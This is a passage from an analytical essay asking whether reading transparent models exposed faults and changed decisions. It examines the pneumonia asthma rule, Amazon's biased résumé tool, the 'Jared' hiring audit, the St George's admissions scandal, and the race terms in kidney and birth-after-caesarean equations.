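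The timing also makes it unlikely that the index replaced the network. Fine and his colleagues published the index in January 1997, a month before Cooper and colleagues published their comparison of the eight models. Cooper's team took the logistic regression in that comparison unchanged from a 1995 study by Fine's group. It differed from the index by using albumin and liver tests, which the index leaves out. Fine's group was therefore already building tools from logistic regression while the machine-learning researchers were testing alternatives, so doctors would probably have got the index even if the network had never existed.

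Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, which Thomas Marrie and others published in 2000. It tested the index as part of a standard plan of care, and hospitals used fewer resources "without causing adverse effects on the well-being of patients". The trial is better evidence about the inpatient-only assumption than any test on old records, because doctors actually sent patients home. It suggests that the assumption is roughly right for low-risk patients on average.

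An average can hide harm to a small group, though. Suppose the index had led doctors to send home ten asthmatic patients they would otherwise have admitted, and that this raised each patient's risk of death from 6% to 20%, as in the previous section's invented hospital. The expected number of extra deaths would be 1.4, too few to notice in a trial of 1,743 people.

More accurate models have since become available, but they haven't replaced the index. Wang and colleagues tested it on 34,720 patients and found an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for a random forest. They still consider the index a very strong tool because it is easy to use. Doctors can have good reasons to choose a simple model even if nobody has found anything alarming in a complicated one.

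### How much does the silence matter?

The 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention the asthma rule, but that is weak evidence that it didn't exist. Both papers are about methods, and Ambrosino and colleagues say they chose not to emphasise the results of their rule learner. It produced 738 rules, and the researchers had no special reason to print that one. They may also have found it after they wrote the papers, since Caruana's accounts don't give an exact date.

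Some rough numbers may help. Suppose that a first-hand account like Caruana's deserves 90% confidence to begin with, and that if the rule was real, there was a 30% chance that one of the three papers would mention it. Finding no mention then lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1} \approx 86\%.$$

The inputs are guesses, but the result doesn't change much unless you think the authors would almost certainly have mentioned the rule. The GA2M then brings the probability back up, because it learned the same pattern from the same patients.

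The absence of the decision from the papers is more of a problem. A decision not to run a trial might appear only in minutes or in a report to a funder. But the 2005 paper discusses at length what would have to be true for a neural network to help patients. If the group had earlier rejected networks because they might contain undetected problems, it would be natural for that discussion to show some trace of the concern. If you start out 80% confident that the decision was made, and think there was a 60% chance it would have left a trace, the same calculation lowers your confidence to about 62%.

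Some of the record supports Caruana on this point. Cooper and colleagues describe in 1997 how a trial might work, with some doctors having access to a decision aid and others not, so they had certainly considered a trial, but they don't say which model they would use. Ambrosino's 1995 report for the University of Pittsburgh on choosing between rules might contain the asthma rule, but minutes of the project's meetings would be the best evidence of a decision.

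### The five questions

| Question | Answer | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone read the model? | Yes for the rules, taken one at a time. No for the network. | Well. Cooper and colleagues described both in 1997. |
| Did reading it reveal the fault? | Probably. The team already knew the general risk of using inpatient data, and the rule would have given them a specific case. | Well for the pattern, which Caruana and colleagues found again in 2015. Only by recollection for the discovery in the 1990s. |
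| Did a decision change? | Probably, but the decision may only have been not to propose the network for a trial. | Poorly. No project paper mentions it, and the 2005 paper recommends studying a network. |
| Was the reading the reason? | It may have been one reason. The team also wanted models that worked on paper, and the network had no clear lead in 1997. | Poorly. Only Caruana gives the reason. |
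| Who says so? | One participant, about twenty years later. | His account is consistent over time, but no second witness has confirmed it in print. |

Someone probably did read a strange rule about asthma, and the rule reflected a real and dangerous pattern in the data. The claim that this rule led the team to give up a much better model is much less certain. No hospital was using the network, so at most the team dropped a candidate before its trial, and the accuracy they gave up was probably closer to 0.02 than to 0.09.

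## Hiring tools known through press reports

Amazon published nothing about its résumé tool, so almost everything outsiders know about it comes from Dastin's October 2018 article for Reuters. His five sources spoke anonymously, and no member of the team appears to have given an account under their own name since. In the pneumonia case, by contrast, anyone can compare Caruana's recollections with the researchers' papers.

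### What the five sources described

In 2014, Amazon set up a team in its Edinburgh engineering hub to build software that could search the web for people worth recruiting. The team grew to about a dozen people. One source told Dastin that everyone wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and "spit out the top five".

The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. It trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars.

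By 2015, Amazon had noticed bias in the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources didn't name. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", though only one of the five sources mentioned this.

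Amazon then edited the programs to make them neutral to "these particular terms", but the sources said the models might still have found other ways to discriminate. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, so the project probably continued for a year or more after the discovery. Some retellings omit this gap. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), for example, the project ends a year after it began.

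### How a model can penalise a word

Dastin doesn't report what the models were built to predict. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?* assumes that the model learned from who got hired, while Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, assumes that it looked for résumés resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers. Either method can penalize the word "women's", but for different reasons.

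Suppose a company has 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women, all equally qualified. It hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The model's data does not include anyone's sex, but 50 of the women used the word "women's" on their résumés, and the company hired 10% of those 50.

| Résumés | Number | Hired | Odds of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 50 | 5 | 5/45 ≈ 0.111 |
| Without "women's" | 950 | 175 | 175/775 ≈ 0.226 |

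In a logistic regression with only this term, the weight on "women's" is the natural logarithm of 0.111/0.226, or about −0.71. If the company had hired 20% of the women as well, the weight would have been zero, however few women had applied. So on The Spoke's assumption, the weight would be negative only if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the applicants who wrote "women's" than of the others, even if most of the résumés came from men.

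On Goodman's assumption, the imbalance is enough. Suppose the model learns to tell the résumés of 1,000 past engineers, a fifth of them women, from 1,000 résumés on the web, half of them from women. If a quarter of women in both groups use the word, it appears on 50 of the engineers' résumés and 125 of the others. The weight is then

$$\ln\frac{50/125}{950/875} \approx -1.0,$$

even if the company has always hired fairly. This version would suit a tool for searching the web, but there is no way to tell from Dastin's article which one Amazon used. Someone who saw only the weight couldn't tell either. A negative number could be a sign of past discrimination by recruiters, or just of a shortage of women among the engineers.

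Neutralising the word leaves other proxies for sex in place. Suppose that 30 of the women at the first company went to a women's college, that 20 of those 30 also wrote "women's", and that the company hired 10% of the women in each group. A logistic regression on both terms gives "women's" a weight of about −0.58 and the college about −0.36. If the developers delete "women's" and retrain the model, most of that word's penalty moves to the college, whose weight becomes −0.70.

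They can delete the college too, but the next proxies are much harder to see. Suppose "captured" appears on 40% of the men's résumés and 20% of the women's. By itself it would get a weight of about +0.09, which nobody reading a list of weights would find suspicious. But a model with thousands of such terms could combine them to distinguish men from women almost perfectly. It would then predict a chance of about 20% for the men and 10% for the women, as it would if sex were one of its inputs.

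Reading a model therefore works well for finding a bias in one or two obvious terms, but poorly for finding one spread over thousands. Comparing the average scores of equally qualified men and women would reveal the spread-out bias, though not which terms were responsible. Some hiring tools have no obvious terms. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes assessments in which applicants play games and algorithms may use their reaction times. Reaction time could be a proxy for age or disability, but a weight on it doesn't look odd the way a weight on "women's" does.

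### Did anyone read the weights?

Dastin doesn't name the type of model or explain how the team discovered the penalties. In his article, only Nihar Shah, an outside computer scientist, comments on interpretability, saying that making such algorithms interpretable was "still quite far off". Shah was talking about the field in general, so his remark isn't evidence that Amazon's models were opaque.

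The details suggest that somebody looked at individual terms. A developer worried about bias might think to test "women's" by scoring a résumé with and without the word, but would be unlikely to think of testing "captured". The sources also said that the algorithms learned to give little significance to skills common to most IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code, which sounds like a description of a model with a weight for each term. If all 500 models had 50,000 weights each, there would have been 25 million weights, far too many to read, but a developer could have sorted the weights in one model by size and looked at the extremes.

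The team could also have learned the same details by comparing résumés that scored well with those that scored badly and counting which words were more common in each group. This method works even on an opaque model. The editing does not prove that the models were readable either, since developers can make any model neutral to a word by removing it from résumés before scoring them.

Amazon may have found the fault by testing the system and only then read the model to explain it. Dastin writes that the company realised the system wasn't *rating* candidates neutrally, which describes its output. The team may have first noticed that women were getting fewer stars, then looked for the terms responsible.

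It seems somewhat more likely than not that someone at Amazon read a list of terms and weights. This inference rests on a few details in a news story, and one of the most useful, the verbs, comes from a single source.

### Why the project ended

Amazon made at least two decisions about the tool, first to edit the models and later to abandon them. The evidence linking the bias to the edits is about as strong as anonymous sources can provide, because the edits targeted the terms that the tool had penalised.

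The link between the bias and the closure is much weaker. Dastin's sources said that executives "lost hope for the project", and that problems with the underlying data led the tool to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), in the trade magazine Recruiter, supports this second reason. It reports that Amazon dropped the project for many reasons, including that the tool never returned strong candidates.

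Recruiter doesn't identify a source for that. If the information came from Amazon, the company had a motive, since an employer would probably rather be known for a failed experiment than for discrimination. But Dastin's sources, who had described the bias in detail, gave the same reason, so it is unlikely to be only a cover story.

The two faults, results returned "almost at random" and a consistent preference for men, are compatible if the randomness concerned ability. A model can fail to identify good engineers and still lower a résumé's score whenever the word "women's" appears. The sources may also have been describing different models, or the same models before and after the edits.

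Amazon would very likely have closed a tool this poor even if nobody had noticed the bias. Whether it would have closed a biased tool that worked well is unknown. One source told Dastin that Amazon had since formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, "this time with a focus on diversity". That suggests the company had taken the problem seriously but didn't consider it a reason to give up on automated screening.

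Accounts also differ on how much recruiters used the tool. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems but said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", a statement also quoted in Meyer (2018), *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

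Both statements could be true. Upturn (2018), a research group that studies technology and civil rights, points out that hiring is a series of small decisions. A recruiter who contacts the people near the top of a list may not consider that an evaluation, but a woman near the bottom never hears about the job, and nobody evaluates her. Recruiter's description of a trial that Amazon never extended to a larger group is probably closest to the truth, though real people may have missed out during the trial.

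### What Amazon built next

One of Dastin's sources said that Amazon was still using a "much-watered down version" of the tool for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases.

In 2022 the news site Recode reported on a leaked internal paper about a more ambitious successor, Automated Applicant Evaluation. The tool predicts which applicants will succeed in a job and sends them straight to an interview, with no recruiter involved. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign?* quotes the 2021 paper as finding that the model was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact". Adverse impact means that a hiring procedure selects people from one group at a substantially lower rate than people from another.

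The new tool had different training data. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon's Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist*, it learned from current employees' performance reviews, résumés and the assessments they had taken when they applied. Amazon had reportedly already used it to hire software developers, among others. Performance reviews are a better guide to ability than old applications. But ERE says the tool looks for applications that resemble those of high-performing employees, which is close to the second invented example above. If most of the highly rated engineers are men, the tool can again give the word "women's" a negative weight.

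Amazon responds to this risk by testing outcomes. The company confirms on its website that it uses machine learning for some types of job to move candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else, so the software doesn't reject anyone on its own, but the applicants it passes over may be competing for fewer places. Amazon studies each tool before launch and monitors afterward whether results are comparable across gender and race. It says successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool, but gives no figures.

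These checks could catch a bias spread over thousands of harmless-looking terms, which reading would miss, so they are a sensible response to what went wrong in Edinburgh. In its public account of how it keeps the later tools fair, Amazon doesn't mention anyone reading the models, though reading may be how the first tool's faults came to light.

In a more recent article, Amazon describes technology used in initial screening to rate how well candidates fit a job. Candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result in their first round of interviews than candidates evaluated without it. If 25% of candidates normally got a positive result, for example, about 31% would get one with the technology. The figure covers only people who got an interview, so it can't show whether the tool overlooked good candidates. A tool that had learned the interviewers' prejudices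 would also do well on this measure, because it would select the kind of people they already liked.

By 2026 Amazon was selling hiring software to other companies. Reuters' *Amazon Unveils Humanized AI Agent for Mass Hiring* (2026) reports that Connect Talent, which Amazon introduced in April, can interview candidates around the clock and prepare notes for recruiters. It is for large-scale hiring, such as Amazon's seasonal recruitment of about 250,000 people in 2025. On its product page, *Amazon Connect Talent*, AWS promises that recruiters will make the final decisions and that every recommendation will come with "clear, job-related reasoning".

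A recruiter can usefully check that reasoning against the interview transcript, but it explains only one score, and a bias of the kind Dastin described would be very hard to see in it. If a model systematically marked down a certain kind of candidate, each might get a plausible paragraph about lacking relevant experience. The pattern would appear only when someone compared the scores of many candidates.

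Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two recruitment platforms that score CVs. The campaign group found little or no explanation of how the algorithms calculated the scores. It also found two faults without seeing inside either system. The same algorithm could give identical CVs different scores, and generic CVs written by AI scored higher than ones written by people.

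### Jared and lacrosse

Another hiring story from 2018 is less famous than Amazon's but closer to the subject. Mark Girouard, an American employment lawyer, told the news site Quartz about a client that wanted to know what a résumé-screening algorithm selected for before deciding whether to use it. An audit, apparently by the vendor, showed that the tool's two strongest predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. According to Quartz, the client did not use the tool.

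The story has circulated widely since. *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), an article by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, opens with an imagined workplace full of men called Jared who once played lacrosse.

A model can easily learn something this silly. Suppose an employer has 200 staff and rates 40 of them, or 20%, as strong performers. If a term appears on exactly three résumés, the chance that all three belong to strong performers is about

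$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. But résumés contain a great many rare terms. If 500 of them appear three times each, about four will look like perfect predictors of success by luck alone, and "Jared" could be one of them. Lacrosse could be luck as well, or it could be a proxy, since in the United States the sport has long been associated with white and well-off families.

If the Jared finding was a fluke, the pattern wouldn't have held for employees outside the training data, so the tool's poor predictions for them would have revealed a problem without anyone reading the model. The penalty for "women's" is more like the asthma rule. If a company keeps hiring fewer women, a tool that shares this bias will look accurate when tested against the company's own decisions. So the fault in the Jared case was probably easier to find by other means, although the story is the more memorable example of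 what reading a model can find.

But the client may not have had those other means. To test the tool's accuracy, it would have needed résumés and performance ratings for many of its own staff, and some months if it wanted to follow new hires. *Automating Discrimination* observes that developers sell hiring tools without evidence that they identify qualified people. A buyer in that position can ask quickly and cheaply which factors matter most, and the answer may be enough to decide whether to use the tool.

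The client also had a legal reason to ask. As Goodman explains, American law prohibits hiring procedures that disproportionately exclude people of a particular sex, race or religion, even if the employer never intended it. Rejected applicants rarely sue, because they seldom find out which procedure excluded them. But an employer taken to court would have trouble explaining why it preferred people called Jared. The client may have rejected the tool because it seemed inaccurate or because it seemed indefensible, but in either case the list of factors led it to do so.

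Even so, the audit may not have involved reading a transparent model. Quartz didn't explain the method, and a ranking of the most important factors could have come from the model's weights, an explanation tool or tests on altered résumés. The story also depends on one lawyer, who named neither the client nor the vendor, presumably for confidentiality, so nobody else can check it. If the lawyer wasn't present at the audit, the account of its result is also secondhand.

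### The five questions for both tools

| Question | Amazon's résumé tool | The "Jared" tool |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone read the model? | Possibly. The details suggest a weight for each term, but Dastin doesn't name the type of model. | Unknown. Someone could obtain a ranking of factors, by a method nobody has described. |
| Did reading it reveal the fault? | Possibly. A test may have revealed the bias first, and reading may then have identified the terms. | Probably, if the ranking came from the model itself. |
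| Did a decision change? | Yes. Amazon edited the models and later closed the project. | Probably. The client was undecided and then did not use the tool. |
| Was the reading the reason? | Possibly for the edits. Probably not for the closure, since the tool also recommended unqualified people. | Probably. The client had asked for the information in order to decide. |
| Who says so? | Five unnamed people, through one reporter. Amazon disputes only how recruiters used the tool. | One named lawyer, through one reporter. |

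## An official inquiry and published medical equations

Nobody outside Amazon has seen the weights in its résumé tool, but the weights are on record for a London medical school's admissions program and for two kinds of equation that American doctors used for years. We can therefore check what people did once they could see those weights, and for a long time they did very little.

### The admissions program at St George's

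In the 1970s, staff at St George's Hospital Medical School rejected about three quarters of applicants on their written forms alone. About 70% of those interviewed got an offer, so the first sift largely determined who got in. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate their decisions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and make the process more consistent.

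Franglen adjusted the program himself, so this wasn't machine learning in the modern sense. But he fitted it to past human decisions, as developers do with many hiring models, and it picked up the selectors' prejudices in the same way. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

The national application form had no question about race, so the program used surnames and places of birth to class people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law, investigated the school and published its report in February 1988. It found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average, as IEEE Spectrum reports.

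Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, wrote that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. If those 60 would have received offers at the usual 70% rate for interviewees, the program denied places to up to 42 people a year. After the inquiry, the school tried to contact people who might have been harmed and offered places to three of them.

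Franglen had tested the program in 1979 by running it alongside the human selectors. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the two agreed 90–95% of the time, which is a slightly different measure. Either way, the test couldn't have exposed a prejudice that the panel shared, and it would have counted against a fairer program. If Franglen had removed the penalties and kept the number of interviews the same, up to 60 people would have gained an interview and as many others would have lost one. That would have changed up to 120 of the 2,000 decisions, or 6%, and agreement with the panel could have fallen from 95% to 89%.

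### How the bias came to light

*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out. While interviewing applicants, he noticed a handwritten number on each form and suspected that it decided who got an interview. He wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected students. The one reply didn't address his concerns, and the dean told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the program.

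In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door while William Evans, a junior administrator, was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as a Caucasian man, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the entry to a non-Caucasian woman, and the score became 37. High scores were bad, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first applicant and reject the second.

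So Collier found the fault by testing the program, without looking at its rules. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties the commission reported, 15 for the name and three for being a woman. This match is good evidence that Collier remembered the result correctly after 34 years, although he may have reread the commission's findings before he wrote.

Investigators relying on outcome figures would have looked at other schools. Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, had recently compared the share of students with non-European names at London's medical schools. It was about 12% at St George's and 5% at Westminster Medical School. Nobody could tell whether either figure was fair, because nobody knew how many people from ethnic minorities had applied.

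Other people at the school had already seen what the program was doing. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and "saw nothing wrong". In IEEE Spectrum's version, the review took place some years after the program came into use. Staff noticed that the program considered names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", according to an internal memo that Collier quotes.

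IEEE Spectrum also says that Collier and Burke acted because they had heard about the internal review. If so, the staff who read the rules contributed indirectly to the program's end. But Collier says he knew nothing about the program's contents until he saw Evans's screen, and his account is the better source because he was there.

Collier and Burke wrote to the commission the next day. From then on it mattered a great deal that someone could read Franglen's program, because it contained the number of points an applicant lost for having a foreign name, which a prejudiced selector rarely writes down. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities, and that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a computer program.

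The commission found the school guilty of discrimination but did not serve it with a formal notice. It recommended that everyone who uses a selection program find out what it contains. Many staff at St George's did not know, and Lowry and Macpherson note that those who did know failed to report the bias. The commission also wanted the national application form to ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with those who applied.

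### A race term in kidney equations

Published medical equations openly included a similar kind of term. Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of around 100, and a value that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly means injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

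The MDRD equation of 1999 took its name from a study called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease. In its most widely used form, it multiplied the estimate by 1.212 if the patient was Black. Its successor in 2009, from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), used 1.159. For a man whose creatinine level $c$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

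$$\text{GFR} \approx 141 \times \left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.159 \text{ (if Black)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so this is a transparent model with one weight per feature. The weight for being Black is the natural logarithm of 1.159, or about +0.15.

The researchers derived the number by fitting the equation to data from 8,254 people whose GFR had been measured directly, according to *Kidney function estimation equations*. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how they chose the variables with a stepwise procedure, testing each and keeping those that improved the prediction, which were creatinine, age, sex and race. Black participants had a higher measured GFR than other participants with the same creatinine level. The researchers suggested that Black people had more muscle and so produced more creatinine.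 *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes this explanation and the objections to it.

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times 0.9. Without the race term, his estimated GFR is

$$141 \times 4^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{50} \approx 141 \times 0.187 \times 0.704 \approx 18.6.$$

If he is Black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159 and gives 21.5. In the United States, an adult can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR is 20 or lower. A Black man would therefore not qualify with the same results that would qualify a white man.

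The Black man would have to wait until his estimate without the race term fell to 20/1.159, or about 17.3. If that estimate were falling by three points a year, he would qualify about 11 months later than the white man.

The 2021 replacement equation gives 19.7 for both men. The researchers refitted the equation without the race term instead of just deleting the term, so the other numbers in it changed too. As a result, the white man's estimate rises by about one point and the Black man's falls by almost two.

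### Twenty-two years in plain view

Anyone could see the race term in the published equations, and many American laboratories printed two estimates on each report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Even so, 22 years passed between the MDRD equation and the 2021 equation, which left the term out.

In 2020, as pressure grew to take race out of medical calculators, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force that involved 97 experts and patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) describes a dispute between people who thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners and people who thought it was unscientific to have included race as a yes-or-no variable. The task force recommended removing race in 2021. The network that runs American organ transplantation then required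 hospitals to use the new equation from July 27, 2022.

One argument for removal is that race is a poor stand-in for whatever affects creatinine. If muscle is the reason for the adjustment, a slightly built Black woman shouldn't get the same 15.9% increase as a Black bodybuilder. Race is also a social category whose definition varies by country and period, which is why international kidney guidelines advise against using it in these equations. The 2009 equation has no rule for a patient with one Black parent.

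The other argument is that the race term delayed care, and there is evidence that it made estimates worse for some of the patients who most needed accurate ones. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) looked at Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45 and averaged 31.8. The 2009 equation's estimates averaged 34.9 with the race term and 30.1 without it, so the term turned an average underestimate of 1.7 into an average overestimate of 3.1.

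*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* (2021) estimated that dropping the term would put another 981,038 Black adults in the range for kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Whether that is good for them depends on whether kidney function is estimated more accurately with or without the term. Some would get treatment earlier, and others would get a diagnosis they didn't need.

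### Accuracy and drug doses

Researchers disagree about how much removing race reduced the equations' accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) contrasts two studies. Inker and colleagues refitted the CKD-EPI equation without race and found that it placed patients in the right stage of kidney disease about as often as before, with a modest bias remaining. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving race out of creatinine equations produced a larger bias and lower accuracy, even after adjusting for various other influences on creatinine.

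A study from Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026), suggests why both sides can find support. Average estimates for residents of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin were 3.2 and 4.6 points higher than for people of non-African descent with the 2009 equation, but about 9 to 10 points lower without the race term or with the 2021 equation. If the groups' kidneys work equally well, the old equation corrected too much and the new one corrects too little. But these are all estimates, so they can't show which equation is more accurate for each group.

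The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce or withhold some of them when a patient's GFR is low. An estimate that is too low can leave a cancer patient with too little chemotherapy or keep the patient out of a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation in which Casal and colleagues applied the 2009 equation, with and without its race term, to 340 Black patients from early-stage drug trials and compared the resulting recommendations for ten cancer drugs. Without the term, the number of patients who would need a lower dose or be ineligible rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. For some drugs, the two versions led to different recommendations for as many as 18% of patients.

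For diabetes drugs the effect seems to be much smaller. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) compared the 2009 and 2021 equations for 300 Black patients at a clinic and 10,000 simulated ones, and found that the change made little difference to doses or eligibility. The two results are compatible because a few points of GFR matter only to patients close to a drug's cut-off, and the number of such patients varies with the drug and the clinic. Casal's group also simply deleted the race term, which lowers a Black patient's estimate more than the refitted equation usually does.

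According to *CYSTATIN C*, the professional federation of European laboratories, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation but without the separate value for Black patients. The federation's stated reason is that Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. The 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who aren't Black, so keeping it avoids making most patients' estimates slightly worse. A laboratory that follows this advice would report 18.6 for both men in the example.

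Cystatin C, a blood protein that also rises when the kidneys fail, may eventually make the argument unnecessary. Including race makes no difference to the accuracy of equations based on it. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that equations combining cystatin C with creatinine match measured GFR better than equations using creatinine alone, with a smaller gap between racial groups. Race was a proxy for information that creatinine does not provide, and a second blood test is a better way to get it.

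A 2026 study of patients at one American hospital, subtitled "A Policy Change Is Not Enough", found that changing the equation was not enough to give Black patients equal access to transplants. Other hospitals may differ.

### The calculator for birth after a caesarean

American doctors once expected women who had delivered by caesarean to do so for every later birth. From the mid-1980s, evidence accumulated that many of these women could safely attempt a vaginal birth. In 2007 a research network supported by the National Institutes of Health published a calculator that estimates the chance of success. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* notes that the main professional body for American obstetricians endorsed it.

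The calculator is a logistic regression with a weight of −0.671 for African American women and −0.680 for Hispanic women. Each of these roughly halves the odds of success. Take a 30-year-old with a body mass index of 30 who has never given birth vaginally, and whose first caesarean was for a reason unlikely to recur. If she is white, her log-odds are

$$3.766 - (0.039 \times 30) - (0.060 \times 30) = 0.796,$$

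which is a 69% chance of success. If she is Black, they are 0.796 − 0.671 = 0.125, and her chance is 53%.

That difference could change the advice she gets. *Automating Racism* explains that women with scores below 60% who attempted a vaginal birth had twice as many complications as women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. A doctor who treated 60% as a cut-off would encourage the white woman to attempt a vaginal birth and advise the Black woman to schedule a caesarean.

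The weights may be a bad guide even if they describe past births correctly. An attempt at a vaginal birth fails when a doctor decides during labour to operate. If doctors made that decision sooner for Black and Hispanic women, the records would contain more failures for them, and the calculator's lower predictions would reflect the doctors' habits rather than a difference in the women themselves. This would again be confounding by treatment, but here the care makes the group look worse in the data. The calculator could then help preserve the pattern by discouraging these women from attempting a vaginal birth.

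The network published a version without race and ethnicity in 2021, 14 years after the original. The new version includes whether the woman needs treatment for chronic high blood pressure.

It will be hard to tell how much difference the change has made. Chehab, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) report in *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* that the rate of vaginal births after a caesarean rose from 10.7% in 2010 to 16.2% in 2020, while the old calculator was still in use. Any further rise since 2021 could be part of that trend.

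The medical stakes are also less clear than they appear. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* (2025) found that Black and Latina women had more severe complications after a planned caesarean than after a vaginal birth, while white women had similar rates after both. But this comparison leaves out attempts at vaginal birth that ended in an unplanned caesarean. Black women who had an unplanned caesarean had the highest estimated risk of any group in the study, and a woman deciding whether to attempt a vaginal birth doesn't know whether she will have one.

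### The same number, judged differently

Doctors had known for years before 2020 that these equations included race, and the people who built them believed the race terms made predictions more accurate. Critics argued that the equations treated a social category as if it were biological, to the detriment of Black patients. The change came when enough doctors accepted the critics' view. At St George's, the staff who noticed the rules about names accepted Franglen's assurance, but Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal as soon as he saw what it did.

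The asthma rule was different because the doctors on the pneumonia project already believed that asthma was dangerous, so a reader could see at once that the model contradicted medical knowledge. The race terms agreed with what many doctors believed at the time, so reading them caused no concern. People who read a model are therefore much more likely to notice patterns that surprise them than prejudices or assumptions they share.

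People may also not have needed to see the weights to object. Collier was already worried about discrimination, and he ran his test because the screen included questions about sex and ethnicity. A doctor using the birth calculator had to enter the patient's race, which was enough to show that race affected the result. A neural network that required the same information would have been open to the same complaint.

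The visible weights mainly made the effect easier to measure and correct. Researchers could divide the estimates for Black patients in existing records by 1.159 and count how many diagnoses would change. European laboratories could drop the term without waiting for a new equation. With an opaque model, researchers would have needed access to the software to count the changed diagnoses, and entering every patient as white might have had unpredictable effects.

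| Question | St George's program | Kidney equations | Birth calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone read the model? | Yes, though many of the staff who relied on it never did. | Yes. The multipliers were in print from the start. | Yes. The weights were in print from the start. |
| Did reading it reveal the fault? | Some staff noticed the rules and accepted them. Collier found the bias by testing. | The term was always visible. Opinion about whether it was a fault changed. | The same as for the kidney equations. |
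| Did a decision change? | Yes. The school gave up the program after Collier and Burke complained. | Yes, in 2021, after 22 years. | Yes, in 2021, after 14 years. |
| Was the reading the reason? | Mostly not. It gave the commission proof, but a test and a complaint started the inquiry. | Only in part. Critics used the visible number, but changing views about race in medicine explain the timing better. | Probably only in part, for the same reason. |
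| Who says so? | An official inquiry, a medical journal at the time and a first-hand account written 34 years later. | Published equations, and the task force's published recommendation. | Published versions of the calculator. The reasons for the change are less well documented than the change itself. |

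## Public agencies that could read their own models

The race terms in medical equations stayed in use for years after anyone could read them. More recently, two European public agencies let outsiders examine their models. Austria's employment service published the weights of a model that scored job-seekers, including a negative weight for women. That project ended after a data-protection ban. Amsterdam built a readable model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, then gave journalists copies of it. That project ended after a disappointing pilot.

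### Austria's score for job-seekers

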